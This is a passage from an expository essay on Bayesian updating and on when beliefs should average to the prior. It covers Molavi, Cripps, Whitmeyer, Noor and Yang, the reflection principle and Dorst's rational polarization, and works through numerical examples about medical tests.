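The average posterior is then *uniformly absolutely continuous* with respect to the prior. If there are finitely many states, this condition fails only when people come to give positive probability to a state that had zero prior probability. So if the prior gives every state a positive probability, every distribution of posteriors satisfies the condition.

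The proof adds a signal that never occurs. Suppose all the doctors move from 0.25 to 0.5. They could have applied Bayes' rule correctly if they had expected two signals with equal probability, one leading to 0.5 and the other to 0, and the other never came up. In general, the construction gives each signal that does occur 1/c of its actual probability. The rest, (c − 1)/c, goes to the extra signal, which leads to the belief

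(c μ0 − μ̄) / (c − 1).

The condition on c keeps this belief from being negative, and the expected posteriors now average to the prior. The doctors' average doubled, so c = 2 makes the two signals equally likely. The clinic's "unclear" result worked the same way with c = 1.4, except that patients actually received it.

For the converse, suppose people expect every signal at least 1/c as often as it occurs. Their prior equals the average posterior they expect, so it must be at least 1/c times the actual average posterior. With infinitely many states, this condition can rule out more than beliefs in impossible states. For example, suppose the coin's probability of heads, θ, has a uniform prior and the average posterior has density 1/(2√θ). This average gives probability zero to every set that had probability zero under the prior, but near θ = 0 its density exceeds any fixed multiple of the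 prior density, so no c works.

In Molavi's example, everyone starts with a belief of 0.5. A quarter of them move to 0.8 and the rest to 1. Although every belief rises, these people could be Bayesians who thought a different signal would have lowered their beliefs.

People in Molavi's model can expect a signal that nobody receives without making a mistake, because they all learn about the same fixed state. Suppose a thousand doctors each test the same ill patient with the test that is positive for all of the ill and a third of the healthy. They all correctly move from a prior of 0.25 to 0.5. None of them sees a negative, though some would have if the patient had been healthy.

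Molavi shows that if the signal probabilities people expect must match the actual ones, the average posterior must again equal the prior. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) imposes an intermediate condition. By Molavi's account, it lets people misjudge the probabilities, but they must consider possible exactly those signals that can occur. The prior must then lie in the interior of the convex hull of the posteriors.

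| Prior | Posteriors | Chances correct | Chances wrong, no extra signals | Any view of the signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 (37.5%) and 0.1 (62.5%) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.1, half each | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| 0.25 | Always 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| 0 | Always 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

A laboratory experiment on updating therefore tests both the rule that people use and their idea of how the experimenter produces the evidence. Shmaya and Yariv show that if nothing restricts that idea, "anything goes", including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. They suggest that generating the information during the experiment can restrict that idea. Experimenters can also ask people beforehand how often they expect to reach each belief, the extra information that Bohren and Hauser use in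 work that Molavi cites. The doctors who all moved to 0.5 would have to say that they had expected to reach a lower belief some of the time. The excess-movement test uses neither safeguard.

### Averages taken by someone with a different prior

An average of 0.3 can also be another person's expectation, as with the hospital director whose prior was 0.4. A colleague whose prior is 0.5 expects the doctor's belief to average 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. The colleague's belief will be 0.75 after a positive result or 0.25 after a negative one, and the doctor, who thinks a positive has probability 0.375, expects the colleague's belief to average about 0.44. Each therefore expects the test to move the other's belief part of the way towards their own.

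With two states, the formula for changing priors shows how far. Let p be the doctor's prior and p′ the colleague's. The colleague expects the doctor's posterior to average

p + (p′ − p) × Var / (p(1 − p)),

where Var is the variance of the posterior under the doctor's own probabilities. The fraction is the share of the doctor's uncertainty that the test removes on average. For the 75/25 test it is 0.0375 / 0.1875, or 20%, so the colleague expects a fifth of the gap to close. It is 12% for the 80/40 test, which is a garbling of the 75/25 test, and 100% for a perfect test.

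Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, call the general result "information validates the prior". If two people agree on how an experiment works, each expects the other's posterior to lie, on average, between the two priors, and closer to their own prior when the experiment is more informative. With two states, this follows from the formula, because a more informative experiment has a larger variance, which cannot exceed p(1 − p). With more states, their result requires conditions on how the priors and the signals are ordered.

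A single signal can still widen a disagreement. If two people start at 0.1 and 0.25, a positive result on the 75/25 test moves them to 0.25 and 0.5, which widens the gap from 0.15 to 0.25. Before the test, however, both expect the gap to shrink on average, the first to 0.12 and the second to 0.13. If there are only two states, no signal can move one person's belief up and the other's down.

The theorem of Kartik and colleagues also matters to people who share a prior, since one of them may have private information. Suppose a seller can pay to certify good evidence about a product. A buyer who hears nothing becomes pessimistic, so borderline sellers, whose evidence is only just worth certifying, pay to correct this. If a second source will also report, these sellers expect it to raise the buyer's belief anyway, so they stop paying. The buyer can end up worse off with two sources than with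 one. If hiding evidence costs money instead, a buyer who hears nothing is too optimistic about the borderline seller. The seller expects the second source to correct that too, so hiding is worth less and the seller discloses more.

The change-of-prior formula fails if one person rules out a state that the other considers possible. Galperti (2015), in *Hide or Surprise?*, describes a lawyer who thinks that a client has suffered damage of 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars with probabilities 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. The judge is sure that the damage is 0 or 2, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and will order a refund of the amount that seems most likely. If evidence shows that the damage is neither 0 nor 2, Bayes' rule does not determine the judge's posterior. Galperti supposes that the judge then adopts the lawyer's prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

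The lawyer's best investigation sometimes leaves the judge's theory standing and sometimes refutes it:

- Half of the cases have damage of 0 or 2, and there the lawyer proceeds like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. The judge orders a refund of 2 in 30% of all cases.
- In another 30%, the damage is 1, but the evidence could also have come, very rarely, from damage of 2. The judge concludes that it is 2.
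- In the last 20%, the evidence shows that the damage is 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the judge orders 3.

The expected refund is almost 1.8, compared with 1.6 if the lawyer never surprises the judge. The judge's average probability that the damage is 3 rises from 0 to 0.1. This violates even Molavi's condition, because the judge has replaced the prior instead of updating it.

### Rules that keep the average

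People who do not use Bayes' rule can still have beliefs that average to the prior. Suppose a doctor works out the correct posterior but moves only halfway to it, from 0.25 to 0.375 after a positive and to 0.175 after a negative. The probability of a positive is 0.375, so the average belief is 0.375 × 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.175 = 0.25. Moving any other fixed fraction of the way gives the same average, and so does overshooting by a fixed factor, as long as no belief leaves the range from 0 to 1. A doctor who moves one and a half times the correct distance ends up at 0.625 or 0.025, which also average to 0.25.

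Someone who sees only the beliefs cannot tell the halfway doctor from a Bayesian with a weaker test, which is positive for 56.25% of the ill and 31.25% of the healthy. Cripps (2019), in *Divisible Updating*, proves that any rule that satisfies only Bayes plausibility is equivalent to Bayes' rule with the wrong signal probabilities.

Comparing beliefs with outcomes can separate these doctors. Half of the patients whom the halfway doctor puts at 0.375 are ill, as are a tenth of those at 0.175. The overshooting doctor's patients are ill in the same proportions, but this doctor's beliefs are 0.625 and 0.025. Only the Bayesian's beliefs of 0.5 and 0.1 match the proportions and are therefore calibrated. The same comparison helps separate the doctors whose beliefs averaged 0.3. If their prior is wrong and half of the patients are ill, 75% of those at 0.5 are ill. If the results are coin tosses,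 only 25% are.

Checking calibration requires many similar cases with known outcomes, while checking the average belief against the prior does not. Calibration also does not prove that people use their evidence. If a quarter of patients are ill, a doctor who ignores every test and always believes 0.25 is perfectly calibrated. But calibration is the stronger check because it guarantees the correct average. If the share of ill patients at each belief equals that belief, the average belief must equal the share of all patients who are ill.

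van Fraassen and Halpern start from calibration and arrive at the averaging condition. They ask only that a person's probabilities could match the proportions in some population, and go on matching as the person learns. This is possible exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. The halfway doctor meets the requirement, because in some population the weaker test exists. The doctors who always move from 0.25 to 0.5 do not, since no group can be a quarter ill beforehand and half ill once everyone in it has had the test.

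Anyone who knows the result of the halfway doctor's first test can also predict which way a second test will move the doctor's belief on average. After one positive, the doctor believes the patient is ill with probability 0.375, but the actual probability is 0.5. A second positive is therefore more likely than the doctor thinks, and the second test raises the belief to 0.39 on average. After one negative, the second test lowers the belief from 0.175 to 0.169 on average.

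The halfway doctor's belief also depends on whether the results are read together and, if not, in what order. A positive and a negative cancel out, so a doctor who reads both together stays at 0.25. Reading the positive first leads to 0.271, and reading the negative first leads to 0.282. Cripps calls a rule *divisible* if processing evidence in pieces always gives the same belief as processing it all at once. If a rule is not divisible, a long series of results that together carry no information can move a belief a long way.

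Cripps shows that only one kind of updating rule satisfies divisibility and three milder axioms: useless experiments change nothing, the names of signals don't matter, and some evidence could lead to any given belief. A person who follows such a rule translates the prior into a "shadow" belief, applies Bayes' rule to it, and translates the result back. One example is a doctor who takes the square root of every likelihood ratio. When a test result should multiply or divide the odds by 3, this doctor multiplies or divides them by √3, so a positive and a negative result cancel in either order. Squaring the doctor's odds gives the odds of the shadow belief, which change by a factor of 3, as Bayes' rule requires.

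The shadow beliefs average to their prior, but the real ones do not. From a prior of 0.25, the square-root doctor reaches a posterior of 0.366 or 0.161, which average 0.238 when weighted by their probabilities. So a divisible rule need not preserve the average, and a rule can preserve the average without being divisible, as the halfway rule does. Cripps proves that, with more than two states, Bayes' rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies the four axioms, leaves certain beliefs unchanged, and always keeps the prior in the convex hull of the posteriors. With two states, the convex hull condition is too weak to single out Bayes' rule, because the square-root rule also meets it. For example, 0.25 lies between 0.161 and 0.366.

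### Whether more information helps

Blackwell's theorem ranks experiments for people who use Bayes' rule, and the ranking can fail for people who update differently. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example with a gamble that wins 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other. The gamble is worth taking when the probability of the first state is above 0.6. The prior is 0.5, and the person moves halfway from the prior to the correct posterior.

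| Experiment | Correct posteriors, equally likely unless stated | Halfway beliefs | Takes the gamble after | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 0 (1/3) and 0.75 (2/3) | 0.25 and 0.625 | 0.75 | 5 |
| More informative | 0, 0.625 and 0.875 | 0.25, 0.5625 and 0.6875 | 0.875 only | 4.58 |

The better experiment splits the belief 0.75 into 0.625 and 0.875. The gamble is worth taking at both beliefs, but at 0.625 the person's own belief is only 0.5625, so they turn the gamble down.

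Whitmeyer considers updating rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way regardless of which experiment produced it. Among these, Bayes' rule is the only one under which a more informative experiment never does harm and always helps in some decision. If there are more than two states and the distortion is continuous, the only other rule that avoids harm is to keep the same belief whatever the evidence. The result fails outside this class, where Whitmeyer constructs another rule that always rewards better information.

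Underreaction is still a mild fault. An underreacting person may miss a good change of action but never makes a bad one, so some information is never worse than none. Suppose evidence persuades such a person to abandon the action that was best at the prior. The new action's advantage over the old one changes at a constant rate along the line from the prior to the correct posterior, and the person's belief lies between those two points. The advantage is at most zero at the prior and at least zero at the person's belief, so it is also at least zero at the correct posterior.

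People who overreact have no such protection. If the correct posteriors are 0 and 0.5625, nobody should take Whitmeyer's gamble. A person who overshoots to 0.625 will take it and lose 1.875 on average each time, and this loss grows in proportion to the stakes. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) states more generally that if any signal leads to a belief outside the convex hull of the correct posteriors, someone who sets the terms of the decision can make the person's losses as large as they like.

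### Trusting a source only in part

A doctor may also doubt the laboratory's description of its test. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) models a person who gives weight t to the stated experiment and 1 − t to some alternative, and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. Suppose the doctor is 80% sure that the 75/25 test works as described and gives the remaining 20% to a faulty machine that always reports a positive. The doctor then expects a positive with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.8 if the patient is ill and 0.4 if not, and so updates as if using the 80/40 test. The posterior is 0.4 after a positive and 0.1 after a negative. If the machine in fact works, these beliefs average 0.2125, below the prior of 0.25, although the doctor has made no mistake in reasoning.

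Molavi's result lets the analyst invent a new view of the signals for every observation. Noor and Yang instead require the same weight and the same alternative for every experiment that a source might describe, so their model has testable consequences. Under Bayes' rule with complete trust, only a signal's likelihood ratio matters, but under partial trust its rarity matters too. A positive that occurs in 7.5% of the ill and 2.5% of the healthy has the same likelihood ratio of 3, but it moves the doctor's belief in illness only to 0.28, because a faulty machine is a much better explanation for it. The doctor's trust in the stated test falls from 0.8 to 0.13 after this result, but only to 0.6 after the more common positive.

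Noor and Yang prove that, with at least four states, keeping their other axioms for Bayesian updating but dropping the requirement that only likelihood ratios matter leaves exactly the partial-trust rules. The rules of Cripps and Whitmeyer all satisfy that requirement. A 2026 experiment by Saeed, which Noor and Yang cite, gives some evidence against it. People updated less, on average, after signals that were rarer in both states, even though the prior and the likelihood ratio were the same.

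People can also be unsure of the prior. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, attributes departures from Bayes' rule to people having several priors in mind instead of one.

### The reflection principle

Philosophers discuss the averaging condition as a rule about a person's own future beliefs. Under the *reflection principle*, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, the probability a person now gives a proposition should be the average of the probabilities they might give it later, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

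The principle has well-known exceptions. Someone who is certain what they had for lunch today can expect to be less certain in a year, but has no reason to doubt it now. A driver who is about to drink may expect to feel sure, after drinking, of getting home safely, but should not feel sure now. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) groups such cases under forgetting, manipulation and misinformation, and notes that defenders of the principle often restrict it to changes in belief that come from new information.

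This restriction raises the question of how to recognise new information when a person cannot say what they have learned. A glimpse of a sofa in a dim room may change someone's opinion of its colour without making them certain of any statement. Huttegger shows that learning a true proposition could have produced a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors exactly when some weighted average of those posteriors equals the prior. To prove this, Huttegger forms pairs of a state and a label, as with the hospital beds, and the proposition learned is which label came up. The person need not be able to express this proposition, and the weights need not be their own forecast of their later beliefs. If no weights work, learning alone cannot explain the shift, and Huttegger takes this, at least to a first approximation, as a sign of irrationality.

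Bayes plausibility places almost no restriction on a single posterior. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that learning could have produced a belief P′ from a prior P whenever some constant B satisfies P′(ω) ≤ B P(ω) in every state ω. This is the same condition as Molavi's. One change of mind therefore never proves that a person with a positive prior for every state is irrational. To judge whether the change was rational, an observer also has to know which other beliefs the person might have reached.

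Huttegger also applies the result to two people. A doctor whose possible posteriors are 0.1 and 0.5 and a colleague whose possible posteriors are 0.6 and 0.9 cannot have started from the same prior, because no number is a weighted average of both pairs. Philosophers have also extended the reflection principle. Under the *expert principle*, a person should defer to anyone they regard as an expert, just as under reflection they should defer to their later self. Spohn (2023) defends a backward-looking version.

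### Evidence that is hard to read

Suppose a patient is equally likely to be healthy or ill, and the laboratory phones the doctor only if the patient is ill. A doctor who gets a call becomes certain of illness. Without a call, the doctor should become certain of health, but this doctor draws no conclusion from silence and still assigns illness a probability of 0.5. The belief in illness then averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, up from a prior of 0.5, even though the doctor has forgotten nothing and nobody has lied.

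In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) uses an example with this structure to argue that such a shift can be rational. The doctor's belief is exactly right when the patient is ill and unchanged otherwise, so it is never less accurate than before. For every decision, the doctor can expect to choose at least as well after the update as before. A standard Bayesian will object that a doctor who sometimes gets a call learns something from not getting one. Dorst replies that this assumes people can always tell what they have and have not learned.

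People seem able to predict their own changes of opinion. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose between graduate school at Oxford and at Harvard. Most students at Oxford believed in a sharp distinction between statements true by definition and statements true as a matter of fact, while most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no view, and his choice of university was not evidence either way. Yet once he chose Oxford, he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction.

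Dorst counts an update as rational if the person expects it to help, or at least not to hurt, in every decision. Standard Bayesian models also assume that a rational person is always certain which belief is rational. Dorst calls evidence *ambiguous* when this assumption fails. An update on unambiguous evidence meets the standard if and only if it satisfies the reflection principle, but an update on ambiguous evidence can meet the standard and still violate the principle.

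A word puzzle gives the proposed mechanism. Haley sees a string of letters with gaps and has seven seconds to decide whether some English word fits. A fair coin determines whether one does. If there is a word, she finds it half of the time. On the standard analysis, she becomes certain with probability 1/4 and otherwise falls to 1/3, which averages 1/2. Dorst adds that strings with a solution tend to look like words even when she cannot find it. In the simplest version, her rational belief after a failed search is 2/3 if there is a word and 1/3 if there isn't, but she cannot be sure which of the two is rational. The average is now

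1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.58.

These beliefs are never less accurate than the standard ones, and they are more accurate when she misses a word. But her confidence that a puzzle has a solution rises on average, because success is easier to recognise than failure. Over hundreds of independent puzzles, Haley can predict that she will become confident that more than half have solutions, although she now expects about half to. Someone whose puzzles have solutions when the coin lands tails will instead tend to become more confident of tails. Dorst reports an experiment that supports this effect, and suggests that arguments work the same way when people find it easier to spot flaws on one side.

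*Contra Kevin Dorst’s Rational Polarization*, a reply posted online, locates the ambiguity in Haley's prior instead of in the evidence. She should decide beforehand how likely she is to have each experience, including a sense that the string looks like a word, both when there is a solution and when there isn't. Suppose that after a failed search she has this sense in 80% of the cases with a word and 20% of the cases without one. Her belief should then be 2/3 if she has the sense and 1/9 if she doesn't. Together with the searches that succeed, these beliefs average

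0.25 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.5.

The post accepts that real people's beliefs will drift because they cannot keep track of so many probabilities, but it treats the drift as an error to correct.

This answer assumes that Haley knows for certain whether she had the sense. Dorst thinks people can respond to a clue without always being able to tell whether it was there. Bernhard Salow, whose 2018 work inspired Dorst's, agreed that ambiguity and predictable shifts in belief are connected, but concluded that because such shifts are irrational, evidence is never ambiguous in this sense.

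In a comment on the post, Haley's drift leads to a sure loss, but only through a sale she should refuse. With the numbers above, a trader pays her 0.50 for a contract that pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and 0.42, the price she expects to find fair after the search, for a contract that pays 1 if it lands tails. The trader spends 0.92 and is certain to collect 1. But before the search Haley gives tails a probability of 0.5, so the second contract is worth 0.50 to her and she should not sell it for 0.42.

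The trader could instead buy the tails contract after each search, at whatever price matches the searcher's rational belief. This would earn 1/12 per puzzle on average if she always agreed to sell. In Dorst's simple model, however, a trader who could always name that price would reveal the answer. A price of 2/3 for tails would mean that her rational belief in a word was 1/3, which happens only when there is no word. She would then know the coin had landed tails and would not sell.
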